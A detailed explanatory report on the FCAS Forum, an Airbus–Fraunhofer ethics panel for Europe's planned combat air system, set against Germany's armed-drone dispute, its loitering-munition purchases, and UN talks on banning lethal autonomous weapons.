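# The FCAS Forum and Germany's debates on armed drones and autonomous weapons

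## What the FCAS Forum was and how its founders presented it

The FCAS Forum was a panel of engineers, officials, military officers, academics and theologians that met from 2019 to 2023 to discuss the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European air combat system. The aerospace company Airbus set up the forum with the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE), a German research institute that works for the military. Its founders called it the AG Technikverantwortung in German, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology". France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. In June 2026, France and Germany gave up the system's central piece, a new fighter aircraft.

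### The system, and two kinds of weapon

The Forum's two organisers, Keisinger and Koch, described FCAS on the Forum's website as a "system of systems" that would enter service from 2040. It would at first operate alongside the Eurofighter and the French Rafale, and later replace them. Crewed jets would fly with unmanned aircraft called remote carriers, which would protect the pilots and support them in combat. A shared data network, the air combat cloud, would give everyone on a mission the same picture in real time.

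An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft carrying weapons that a human operator aims and fires remotely. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. The two can look identical. In a December 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at FKIE, described one intended FCAS mission in which remote carriers search for enemy air defence vehicles with cameras and signal sensors, software marks the likely ones, and a person checks and identifies them. If a person must also release the weapon, the remote carrier is close to an armed drone, but if no person is involved in those steps, the same aircraft is an autonomous weapon.

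FCAS fits neither description neatly, as the Forum's members knew. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), speakers at the March 2023 meeting distinguished autonomous systems from "automated systems of systems such as FCAS". They cited the Patriot air-defence system, which has run highly automated functions for 30 years while people perform the ethically and legally critical ones. The analogy helps only if someone can identify those critical functions. According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, had told the panel in October 2020 that no ethical guideline yet existed on how far the system might take over decisions from its operator.

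### How the Forum arose

*„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) gives a timeline of the group's origins. By its account, industry and research institutes had worked on a German technology plan for FCAS since 2012, and from 2014 FKIE informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones. An event on artificial intelligence and the military in January 2019 involved the foreign and defence ministries and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green Party. FKIE then proposed making "ethically aligned engineering" part of the FCAS plan, and Airbus proposed a joint working group.

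That group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The agenda in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* lists Koch, Florian Keisinger of Airbus and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, software entrepreneur and author, as the first speakers, outlining the idea. Hofstetter does not appear on any of the later attendance lists. Grohs explained the technology, and a colonel from the defence ministry set out what the customer wanted. Talks on geopolitics, international law and ethics followed in the afternoon. The members decided to work publicly and concentrate on engineering. They met again online in April 2020 and chose standards and certification as their focus. On 14 May 2020, Airbus and Fraunhofer presented the panel to the public with a press statement and an hour-long online discussion.

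The founders presented the panel as their own initiative. The theologian Ellen Ueberschär, who gave the ethics talk at Bad Aibling, welcomed it but added a detail that the founders left out of their launch statement. The panel apparently met a requirement in the defence ministry's concept study for FCAS, on which Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault were working under contract. The study, as Ueberschär quoted it in *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, called for people from different parts of society to accompany the technology's development from ethical, legal and other viewpoints. If she was right, Airbus was in part delivering something its customer had ordered. But the wording she quoted doesn't require a standing panel, a website or minutes, so the founders still had much to decide for themselves. In the same talk, she warned that a panel without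 real access to the project could turn into an ethics-washing machine.

### Who sat on it

Eleven of the 21 people listed for the first meeting came from organisations building FCAS or from the government buying it. Three were from Airbus, one from Fraunhofer, five from the defence ministry, one from the foreign ministry and one from the Federal Intelligence Service (BND). Most of the other ten were academics and policy researchers.

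The forum later brought in more people. The biographies in its *Experts panel* include Ulrike Franke of the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations; Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich; and Anja Dahlmann, who heads the Berlin office of a Hamburg institute for peace research. Hartwig von Schubert, a Protestant theologian and former military chaplain, joined Ueberschär. The novelist Nora Bossong, who had written a book about the United Nations, was also a member. Staff of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (Christian Democrat), the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (liberal), all party-affiliated, took part at various times. Several of these people had a professional interest in limiting autonomous weapons. Bruno Fichefeux, the head of FCAS at Airbus, wrote in his entry that the project needed people with "a more critical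 perspective".

The published agendas list no chair. Koch and Keisinger opened the working sessions, reported on progress and moderated the public launch. Keisinger, a historian by training, had been in charge of Airbus's campaign for FCAS since 2018, so he was promoting the project while helping to run the panel on its ethics. Members received no fee, though the officials and the Airbus managers presumably attended as part of their jobs.

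### What the founders claimed

Airbus' launch statement, *Future Combat Air System* (2020), called the Forum an "independent panel of experts" that would propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for FCAS. Reimund Neugebauer, then president of the Fraunhofer society, to which FKIE belongs, said elsewhere that members were bound only by their conscience. The Forum as an institution is hard to call independent, although nothing in the published papers contradicts Neugebauer's claim about individual members. In the FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Hoke, who then led Airbus's defence division, said that the founders had invited the outside experts and that two of his FCAS managers were permanent members. Neugebauer mentioned that Fraunhofer's defence institutes had joined the FCAS industrial consortium. Fraunhofer FKIE's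 *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* reports that Airbus later hired FKIE to help build the Forum's main product, a simulation called the Ethical AI Demonstrator. Each founder therefore had a stake in the project going ahead.

The founders also claimed to be first, but the scope of that claim varied. Neugebauer said that for the first time in the history of the Federal Republic, work on building in ethical and legal principles accompanied a major defence project from the start. Koch went further in an interview for Janes' *Airbus launches ethics panel for FCAS/SCAF technologies*, calling it "the very first time in history". The FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, a joint article from November 2020, called the undertaking "unprecedented world-wide". Eighteen members signed it, including the general then running FCAS at the defence ministry. In his 2021 essay, Koch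 narrowed his claim to "the very first time in Germany".

None of them compared the project with other arms projects, so the global version of the claim is only an assertion. The German version is more plausible, and the newspaper Die Welt repeated it in a passage that the organisers placed on the FCAS Forum's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. "From the start" also needs qualifying, because by September 2019 the German technology plan was seven years old and the political decision was two years old. But the engineers had not yet begun developing the technology in earnest, so ethical requirements could still change the design cheaply.

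Neugebauer stressed that the panel had to ask how FCAS could meet its military requirements while "ensuring full human control of such a system at all times". He framed this as a problem to solve, although a reader of the press statement could easily have taken it for a promise. The joint article put it more carefully six months later. It said that a system like FCAS would be ineffective and thus pointless without a high level of automation, and then asked "how can we ensure that an automated decision remains a human decision?"

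Koch went further in the 2021 essay. He affirmed the consensus in Germany and among its European partners that a human must make the final decision on the use of armed force. But he argued that democracies must be able to fight "at machine speed", and he objected to a sentence in the defence ministry's 2016 aviation strategy that required operators of unmanned aircraft to be able to intervene immediately at all times. He called such "human-in-the-loop" wording misleading. He considered responsibility more fundamental than the constant possibility of intervention, and wrote that the use of fully automated effectors (weapons, for example) on unmanned aircraft "may well be justifiable, even necessary in certain situations", if engineers design them appropriately.

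These positions of Koch's are consistent if "the final decision" can be made when a commander authorises an automated system for a bounded task, rather than at each shot. But this is less than full control at all times and under all circumstances. A person who sets the limits within which a machine later picks its targets has made a decision, and the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether that is enough. Koch added that designers would have to verify that the system behaves predictably and degrades gracefully when parts of it fail, and he considered any use of uncontrollable technology immoral in itself.

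The founders also promised openness. Airbus said that the website would create "the greatest possible transparency", and Neugebauer said that the public would be able to read the minutes of every meeting. This was unusual for an arms project, and the organisers did publish agendas, lists of participants and minutes. However, the list of meetings omits the online meeting of April 2020. The minutes of October 2020 summarise the discussions but mostly do not identify the speakers, which makes it hard to tell a critic's objection from a manager's reply.

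Finally, they presented the Forum as a European model. The joint article's signatories expected ethics to play only a minor role in the weapons programmes of the most important powers, and wanted Europe to hold the debate "with self-assurance", as an affirmation of its strength. Bossong, Koch and Ansgar Rieks, the deputy chief of the German air force, later called in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung for a "European way" of using AI in defence. The founders also had practical reasons, and openly hoped the Forum would help FCAS win acceptance. Hoke said that a project lasting some 20 years would be hard to carry out without public debate, and would pay only if industry could export the system. Koch wrote in 2021 that large AI projects in defence would hardly find political, social or financial support without public scrutiny of controllability and accountability.

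### The meetings, and the missing partners

The organisers planned two meetings a year and kept to that until the autumn of 2021. In October 2020 the president of the BND, Bruno Kahl, analysed the threats of 2040, the Catholic military bishop Franz-Josef Overbeck spoke on conscience and conflict, and the Vienna professor Sarah Spiekermann presented a method for building values into technical systems. In April 2021 Airbus engineers brought their own paper on responsible AI, and the members decided to build the demonstrator. That autumn they discussed a scenario for it and heard a report on the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The next meeting, on translating humanitarian law into AI, did not take place until October 2022.

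The seventh meeting took place in Berlin on 31 March 2023, with members of the Bundestag invited as guests. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed the mood, and the first long item was a talk on future threats by Ben Hodges, a former commander of US Army forces in Europe. One of his theses was that simple new technologies, used in new ways, threaten sophisticated older ones, which was probably uncomfortable for the planners of FCAS to hear.

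France and Spain, Germany's partners in FCAS, took little part in the Forum. The launch statement included a plan to widen the panel to the partner nations, and the joint article's signatories urged that both countries join "in a timely manner". In October 2020, however, participants heard that, from an engineering point of view, there was no official exchange on ethics with either country. One explanation offered at the meeting was that defence is much more controversial in Germany than in France. Colonel Luis Villar, a Spanish officer who headed his ministry's FCAS office, attended in October 2021. No French official is on any of the Forum's attendance lists, although France was to build the fighter jointly with Germany.

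### The end of the joint fighter

On 8 June 2026, German officials said that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to drop the joint fighter. Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that Airbus and Dassault had fought for months over control and specifications of the €100 billion project. The two air forces also wanted different aircraft, and Merz said that the Bundeswehr had no need for a fighter that could both carry nuclear weapons and operate from a carrier. None of the reported causes concerned ethics or autonomy.

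Part of FCAS is supposed to survive. A German official quoted in Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* said that its "actual core", the network linking aircraft, drones and other components, would continue as a European system, and a European source told Rinke that what remained might keep the name FCAS. These were statements of intent, and *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026. The network matters at least as much as the jet for the Forum's subject, because its software would sort data and propose what to do.

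Within days Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance called "Team Gen 6". On 9 June Hepher and Heine (2026) reported in *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project* that industry sources denied it was an attempt to start a new fighter project. But the next day Michael Schoellhorn, Hoke's successor at Airbus, declared a "clear determination" to build such a jet, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Defence minister Boris Pistorius has not committed himself. In November he said he expected a decision by the end of March 2027, as dpa-AFX reported in *Pistorius* (2026). Germany could join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s.

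Whichever he chooses, it is unclear whether anything like the Forum will accompany the work. Janes reported in 2020 that the panel would last as long as the FCAS programme. The Forum's website lists no successor and no meeting after 31 March 2023, more than three years before the fighter project ended.

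## The dispute over arming the Bundeswehr's drones

Germany argued for about ten years over whether its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, should fly armed drones. Two Bundestag committees settled the matter in April 2022 by approving missiles for the drones, which Airbus supplied. The Forum began its work during this dispute, and several of its members took part in it.

### From the lease to the missiles

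In the summer of 2012, Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, raised the idea of arming German drones. According to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (2021), a foundation close to the Left party, he said that armed drones would protect soldiers and were not a fundamentally new kind of weapon, because the Bundeswehr already had torpedoes and missiles that searched for their own targets. The Social Democrats (SPD) were more reluctant. When the two parties formed a government in 2013, they promised to examine the legal, ethical and security questions before buying combat-capable drones.

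The coalition parties reached a compromise in 2018. Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a paper from the SPD's left wing (unrelated to the FCAS Forum), quotes that year's coalition agreement. The government would lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone able to carry weapons, but the Bundestag would decide separately whether to arm it, after a detailed appraisal under international law, constitutional law and ethics. A Bundestag paper put the cost at €895 million, with €718 million for Airbus and €177 million for the Israeli government. The total included €50 million for the fittings that missiles would need, so the Bundeswehr was paying for part of the armament before parliament had decided whether to arm the drones.

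The defence ministry (BMVg) did not open the promised debate until 2020. The BMVg's *Auftaktveranstaltung im Bundesministerium der Verteidigung für eine offene Debatte* (2020) announced a panel on 11 May with experts, civil society and all the parliamentary groups, which everyone else could follow online. Further events followed later that month. The Bundesregierung's *Einrichtung eines „Waffensystemunterstützungsteams“ für deutsche Kampfdrohnen*, a written answer in July to members of the Left party, put the cost of the series at about €150,000. The members had also asked why the ministry had not invited civilian victims of other countries' drone strikes or the former US drone pilots who had become whistleblowers. The government replied that the debate was solely about the Bundeswehr, which it said obeys the law and answers to parliament. The opponents' main argument, however, was that the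 American experience might be relevant to Germany.

A group of civil-society organisations held its own online hearing in September. The group complained in its invitation, published by Neue Entspannungspolitik (2020), that supporters from the Bundeswehr's own circles had dominated the ministry's debate. The ministry's concluding report, *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (BMVg, 2020), partly supports this complaint. In it, the ministry sets out the critics' objections but also calls arming the drones urgently necessary, so it was campaigning for one result of an appraisal it was running itself.

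By the defence committee's hearing on 5 October 2020, most parties had made up their minds. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) reported that the Christian Democrats, the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD were in favour. The Left had already tabled a motion, *Keine Ausrüstung der Bundeswehr mit bewaffneten Drohnen* (2020), to reject armed drones of any kind. The coalition could not act without the SPD, whose parliamentary group refused in December for the time being, although some of its members on the committee had favoured arming. According to Neue Entspannungspolitik, the group's leader, Rolf Mützenich, pointed to Azerbaijan's massive use of drones against Armenia in that autumn's war. The party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, considered the debate so far insufficient. Ulrike Franke, a member of the Forum, replied in *Drohnenkrieg* (2021) that Germany had discussed hardly any other security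 question so intensively for years. Both had a point, since people had been arguing about it since 2012, but the ministry's own appraisal took less than eight weeks from the first panel to the finished report.

The refusal was also narrower than it looked, because in April 2021 the budget committee approved the Eurodrone, a European successor to the Heron TP that can also carry weapons. No SPD member voted against it or abstained, as Left party members noted in the question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Serienproduktion der „Eurodrohne“*.

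In November 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the FDP agreed to form a government under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz. Their coalition agreement, quoted in Overt Defense's *German Coalition Deal Greenlights Armed Drones, Tornado Replacement* (2021), allowed armed drones "subject to binding and transparent conditions". On 6 April 2022 the defence and budget committees approved 140 missiles for €152.6 million. Prothom Alo reported that 60 were for training and 80 for operations. A draft resolution described by Army Recognition allowed the Bundeswehr to use armed drones in combat only with the Bundestag's explicit approval. It also required the crews to work from the area of operations and ruled out targeted killing. Most of these conditions were already in the principles the ministry had attached to its 2020 report.

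The ministry justified the purchase by citing Russia's attack on Ukraine six weeks earlier. However, the SPD had changed its position three months before the invasion, and the Heron TP is a poor weapon against Russia. Anja Dahlmann, another member of the Forum, had pointed out in *Heron TP* (2020), a paper for the think tank SWP, that the drone is slow and easy to shoot down, which makes it less useful against an equally capable opponent. In its announcement, quoted by Jennings (2022), the Bundeswehr still gave the old reason, the protection of soldiers abroad.

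### Protection, restraint and the threshold for force

The ministry supported this argument with an attack on the German camp at Kunduz, Afghanistan. On 31 August 2019, soldiers there watched through an unarmed Heron 1 drone as the Taliban set up a rocket position. The Taliban fired eight rockets, four of which hit the camp. The drone had given the soldiers early warning and nobody was hurt, but the ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers at once. Drone crews told the ministry's panels that they sat in their container "condemned to watch" when comrades came under fire.

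Opponents questioned whether the Bundeswehr needed armed drones, because no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014 and allies could often provide air support. Few denied that the drones can protect troops. Dahlmann considered the protection argument very strong, but noted that five drones could not cover all the Bundeswehr's camps and convoys.

Supporters also expected drones to reduce harm to civilians. Franke and Scheidt (2020) wrote in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* that a drone can accompany a patrol for up to 30 hours, so its crew sees far more of a target than the pilot of a passing jet does. The crew can strike as soon as it has identified a target, which leaves less time for a civilian to walk into view, and the drone's missile is much smaller than the usual 250-kilogram bomb. British crews in Afghanistan fired on only 7 percent of their flights. But Franke and Scheidt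 did not credit the aircraft alone, noting that British strikes in Afghanistan, under a policy of zero civilian casualties, killed far fewer civilians per mission than American strikes in Pakistan did. This suggests that the risk to civilians from German drones would depend heavily on the orders their crews received.

The dispute was therefore really about the orders. Opponents feared that governments would use force more readily if it didn't risk their own soldiers. Supporters answered that the Bundestag must approve every armed deployment abroad, and Franke and Scheidt remarked that anyone who expected drones to make parliament warlike was really expressing distrust of politicians. Their answer addresses the decision to send troops, but not how often a crew fires once deployed. A Bundeswehr officer had told members of parliament that armed drones should ideally be on the scene before a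 critical incident, and the Left party concluded that more hours of armed flight would mean more deaths.

The ministry's principles partly address this second worry. Except in self-defence, an officer, usually a major or above, must approve any weapon release after consulting a legal adviser, and the decision moves up the chain of command as the risk to civilians grows. Dahlmann observed that these rules took up SPD demands but mostly already applied to the Bundeswehr's other aircraft. The drones would therefore be subject to rules no laxer than those for jets, though their crews might still fire more often.

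Fear of targeted killing came from American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The ministry ruled out such killings by the Bundeswehr under any circumstances, and the 2018 coalition agreement categorically rejected unlawful killings. Franke and Scheidt accepted the German position as sincere, but conceded that Berlin had often avoided taking a clear public position on American strikes of doubtful legality. In January 2020, for example, the Bundestag's research service questioned the legality of the US strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but the government did not publicly adopt its view. Dahlmann thought that weapons shape which options people see, but she did not think that armed drones must lead to unlawful strikes.

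### Why remote control raised the question of autonomy

The Heron TP's crew flies it from a ground station, picks the target and can abort the strike after launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Many opponents nevertheless treated arming it as a step towards weapons that choose their own targets. Dahlmann made this argument most carefully.

She argued that arming the Heron TP would be the first step to further German combat drones, including the Eurodrone and FCAS. She said there were also technical reasons to make drones more autonomous. A remotely controlled drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam and which slows every reaction, so each function moved from the ground station into the aircraft makes it faster and less vulnerable. A single transfer need not look like a decision to build an autonomous weapon, and she didn't expect the next drone or the one after it to be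 one. But she expected many grey areas on the way, and eventually a loss of human control that she called legally and ethically unacceptable.

The ministry replied that licensed military pilots control armed drones at all times, whereas lethal autonomous weapons, which Germany rejects, operate entirely outside human control. The government also objected to the word *Kampfdrohne* (combat drone), because people equated it with autonomous weapons. The lawyer Christian Marxsen likewise left automatic weapons out of *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, his opinion for a Bundestag hearing, since they were not its subject. Franke and Scheidt added that remote control can involve more people in a decision, because commanders and lawyers see the same pictures as the crew.

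All this is correct about the Heron TP, but it does not answer Dahlmann's argument, which was about the drone's successors. The ministry's definition is also so narrow that a weapon could do most of the targeting itself and still not count as autonomous. De Maizière's 2012 remark about missiles that look for their own targets had not helped to keep the debates over armed drones and autonomous weapons separate.

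The argument against arming the drones also has a gap, because refusing missiles for five leased aircraft would not have stopped the development that Dahlmann described. The Eurodrone and FCAS went ahead during the SPD's refusal, and engineers can automate a drone's navigation and search whether or not it carries missiles. Dahlmann herself thought arming the Heron TP was fairly unproblematic in isolation. She wanted a Bundestag resolution on autonomous weapons, which did not exist, and close parliamentary supervision of FCAS.

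### FKIE and the Forum's members in the debate

The Forum launched publicly three days after the ministry's first panel. The dates alone are weak evidence of a joint campaign. The Forum had first met the previous September, and the ministry had planned an earlier opening event but cancelled it at short notice because of the pandemic.

FKIE's informal role as the ministry's representative in the drone debates since 2014 is more telling. Koch and Grohs include it in their timeline of the Forum's origins, so they evidently saw a connection. On their slide, they don't name the speakers or events, or explain what "informally" meant. The role could have been anything from answering technical questions at public meetings to arguing the ministry's case. Either way, it matters to anyone who took an FKIE scientist speaking on drones for a disinterested expert. Airbus, the Forum's other founder, had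 a commercial interest because it held the Heron TP contract.

None of this shows that the two founders used the Forum to promote armed drones. The agendas in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* contain no item on arming drones at any meeting from 2019 to 2023. The October 2020 meeting took place three days before the defence committee's hearing, and Thomas Silberhorn, a junior defence minister, spoke at the dinner the evening before. The drone dispute was widely reported at the time and may well have come up over dinner, but the closest item in the working session was a talk on "man-in-the-loop" design.

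The members who spoke in public did so under their own names, and they disagreed, which suggests that the founders had not chosen them to support the Heron TP. Franke defended armed drones. Dahlmann, who disclosed her membership in her paper, warned of their long-term effects and wrote that a panel led by industry was not enough to oversee FCAS. Frank Sauer had titled a 2014 article "Einstiegsdrohnen", a pun on the German word for gateway drugs. He and Franke discussed the arguments on both sides in an episode of their podcast Sicherheitshalber, ending with whether drones are the first step to autonomous warfare.

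### Loitering munitions

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved first orders for a different kind of armed drone, the loitering munition, which circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. The orders are worth €536 million and go to two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) called these the first attack drones for the German military. They are for the German brigade in Lithuania. The ministry plans to buy tens of thousands in all, according to the dpa report *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

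The Bundeswehr's interest in armed drones predates the Heron TP dispute. According to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, the arms company Rheinmetall worked until 2011 on a system that paired a reconnaissance drone with the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. The Bundeswehr planned to buy two such systems with 42 drones each, but the government dropped the project. Azerbaijan bought the Harop and has repeatedly used it against Armenian troops.

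Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reported that the committee capped each contract at €1 billion, although the ministry had planned framework agreements worth €4.3 billion. DroneXL (2026) adds that the ministry must report on future spending. These financial conditions do not settle who must identify a target, or whether an operator must be able to call off the attack. The ministry's 2020 principles don't clearly settle these questions either, because they cover aircraft that licensed military pilots steer by remote control. Dahlmann's technical argument is also stronger for these drones than it was for the Heron TP, since a brigade on Russia's border has to expect jamming.

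No appraisal like the one in 2020 preceded the vote. Tobias Pflüger, a former Left party member of the Bundestag, complained in a paper for IMI (2026), an anti-militarist research group, that there was hardly any political debate about such a break with the past, while people discussed whether the drones worked. AFP reported criticism of the American billionaire Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Tassev reported in the newspaper junge Welt that the ministry asked the committee that spring to approve a further purchase, this time from Rheinmetall.

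## Germany's position on autonomous weapons at the UN, and the Forum's part in it

When opponents of the armed Heron TP raised autonomy, the defence ministry answered that Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS). Rejecting weapons beyond human control was established policy, included in the coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021. Germany has pursued this mainly at UN talks in Geneva, where states failed in November 2026 to open negotiations on a treaty. How much the rejection restricts Germany depends on which weapons count as autonomous. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a study for the anti-militarist group IMI, Marischka (2023) accused the Forum of working towards a narrow definition.

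### How the CCW works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons would normally become a sixth protocol. A group of government experts prepares texts, and a review conference, held about every five years, can decide to turn them into law. The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing The Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years.

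The rule covers procedure as well as substance. Russia contested the experts' partly online meeting in 2020, and in 2026 it blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day. More often, a reluctant state gets its way without formally objecting, because the others weaken the text in the hope that the state will accept it.

One reason to accept this is that the CCW's parties "do not represent the entire UN, but relevant military players", according to a briefing recorded in the FCAS Forum's minutes of 1 October 2021. A treaty without those players would leave the states most likely to build autonomous weapons free to do so. But the arrangement favours general statements. At the end of 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, none of which bans anything. They cover international humanitarian law, human responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and the interaction of people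 and machines.

### What Germany and France want to ban

Germany's present position took shape in 2021. That April, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and to attach conditions to partly autonomous ones. In June, Germany and France made the same division in a joint paper submitted to the expert group. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

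According to the summary in the Forum's minutes, the paper's first tier would commit states not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. Germany and France defined these as systems "operating completely outside a human chain of command and control". In the second tier, states could have lethal weapons with autonomous functions only if the weapons complied with international law, people remained responsible and accountable at all times and kept "appropriate/sufficient human control", and states adopted safeguards suited to the risks of each system.

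The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "completely". A missile that picks its own target after an officer has ordered its launch is not completely outside a chain of command, and it is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that was. If the ban covers almost no weapons, most of the limits have to come from the conditions in the second tier, where "appropriate" and "sufficient" can be interpreted in many ways.

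Germany and France have since become more specific. *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen, 2026), a critical essay for the Social Democratic peace group Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, quotes their criteria from the German defence ministry's policy on artificial intelligence. The policy took effect on 9 April 2026, and the ministry released a public version in August. Under these criteria, people must understand how a system works, validate the rules for its use and carry out the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires for new weapons. They must also precisely define each mission's objective, types of target, duration and area.

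None of these criteria requires anyone to approve an individual attack. The ministry wrote that human control is not the same as human interaction, and that "not every" use of a weapon requires interaction. How much human involvement is needed depends on the setting, with less needed in air combat or at sea than in a city.

After consulting the foreign ministry, the ministry also defined in a footnote the weapons that Germany wants to outlaw. Such a weapon must be designed primarily to use lethal force "solely against persons". It must also, without any human influence or control, perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it. Only a system with all these features counts. Fersen asked which existing or planned device would meet this definition, and it is not easy to name one.

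Whether FCAS remote carriers would count as LAWS depends on the definition. In the mission that Koch described in 2021, they search for enemy air-defence vehicles. A commander might set the area, the time and the vehicle types, and let the aircraft select and attack targets without further approval. They would then be LAWS under the working definition that *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, describes as prevailing, because no person would directly steer or confirm each attack. They would not be fully autonomous in the Franco-German sense of 2021, because an officer in a human chain of command would have sent them out. They would not be LAWS under the 2026 footnote either, if only because they attack vehicles.

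So FCAS could have far-reaching autonomous functions without contradicting Germany's rejection of LAWS, though not every use of them would necessarily be lawful. The Bundestag researchers point out that no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, but that anyone who uses them must distinguish military from civilian targets, keep the harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions. Commanders can make some of these judgements in advance, but others depend on the situation at the moment of attack, and here the researchers see legal and ethical problems. If a bus stops beside the launcher after the commander has set the mission, a framework of target types and hours doesn't settle whether the attack should go ahead.

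### The case for a wider ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross also proposes two tiers, but would ban much more. Fersen (2026) explains in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that it wants to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict, and weapons used against people. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to strict limits, including on targets, area and duration. The Bundestag's researchers describe this as the approach the CCW is following, but they take it from papers by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and the parties to the CCW have not agreed on it. "Two-tier" can therefore mean quite different treaties, so endorsing the term commits a government to little.

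Even the wider ban might not cover the vehicle-hunting aircraft. If they behaved predictably and attacked only air-defence systems, the argument would be about whether attacking a crewed vehicle counts as attacking people. The second-tier limits would probably matter more to FCAS engineers than the ban would.

Campaigners object in principle to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, argued that delegating such decisions violates human dignity. She also argued that the promise to control these systems conflicts with their purpose, since armies automate to act on more data in less time than people could. People under time pressure tend to trust the machine too much. Israeli personnel reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking human targets in Gaza generated by the AI system Lavender, and often checked only whether the person was male. Human Rights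 Watch (2026), in *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen*, warned that without firm action by states, civilians would remain unprotected against fast-developing military technology.

Fersen's complaint about the Franco-German model is narrower and more relevant to FCAS. He objected that the model leaves open the wide range of cases in which a person formally approves an attack but the machine proposes the targets, sorts them and sets the pace. He also observed that someone who sets a mission framework decides about categories, and no longer about the particular person the system finds.

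In a reply to the Bundestag in April 2026, the government distinguished between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants to ban only the last. In the same reply, it called AI-supported loitering munitions a precondition of credible deterrence. The ministry's AI policy adds that people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than AI systems.

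This is a good answer when the targets are incoming missiles, and Rohrbach herself accepted that autonomous systems can protect civilians in that case. Her Lavender example also partly supports the ministry, because an operator who approves a target in 20 seconds interacts with the system without controlling it. But the ministry concludes that human interaction is sometimes unnecessary, while the example suggests just as strongly that operators need more time and better information. The deterrence argument explains why Germany wants such weapons, and so why it would resist a definition that covered them, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular weapon is under control.

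### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a report that contained "elements of an instrument" but left the instrument's legal nature open. The United States and Russia had pressed for weaker wording until the last night. According to Rohrbach, the final text no longer included the reference to ethical standards, the explicit reference to human rights or the requirement that a person check AI-generated targets. The delegates also weakened or deleted passages about applying existing law, such as when a software update requires a state to review a weapon again. Germany joined the consensus on the report.

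Germany then sided with those who wanted a treaty, having already supported a legally binding protocol in 2024. On 22 October 2026 it was among 50 states, led by Ireland, that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). They proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year. France and Italy backed the plan, but Britain did not. In the UN General Assembly, whose majority decisions are not binding, 163 states supported the call for an agreement from Geneva. Germany was not among the five opponents Fersen listed: Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

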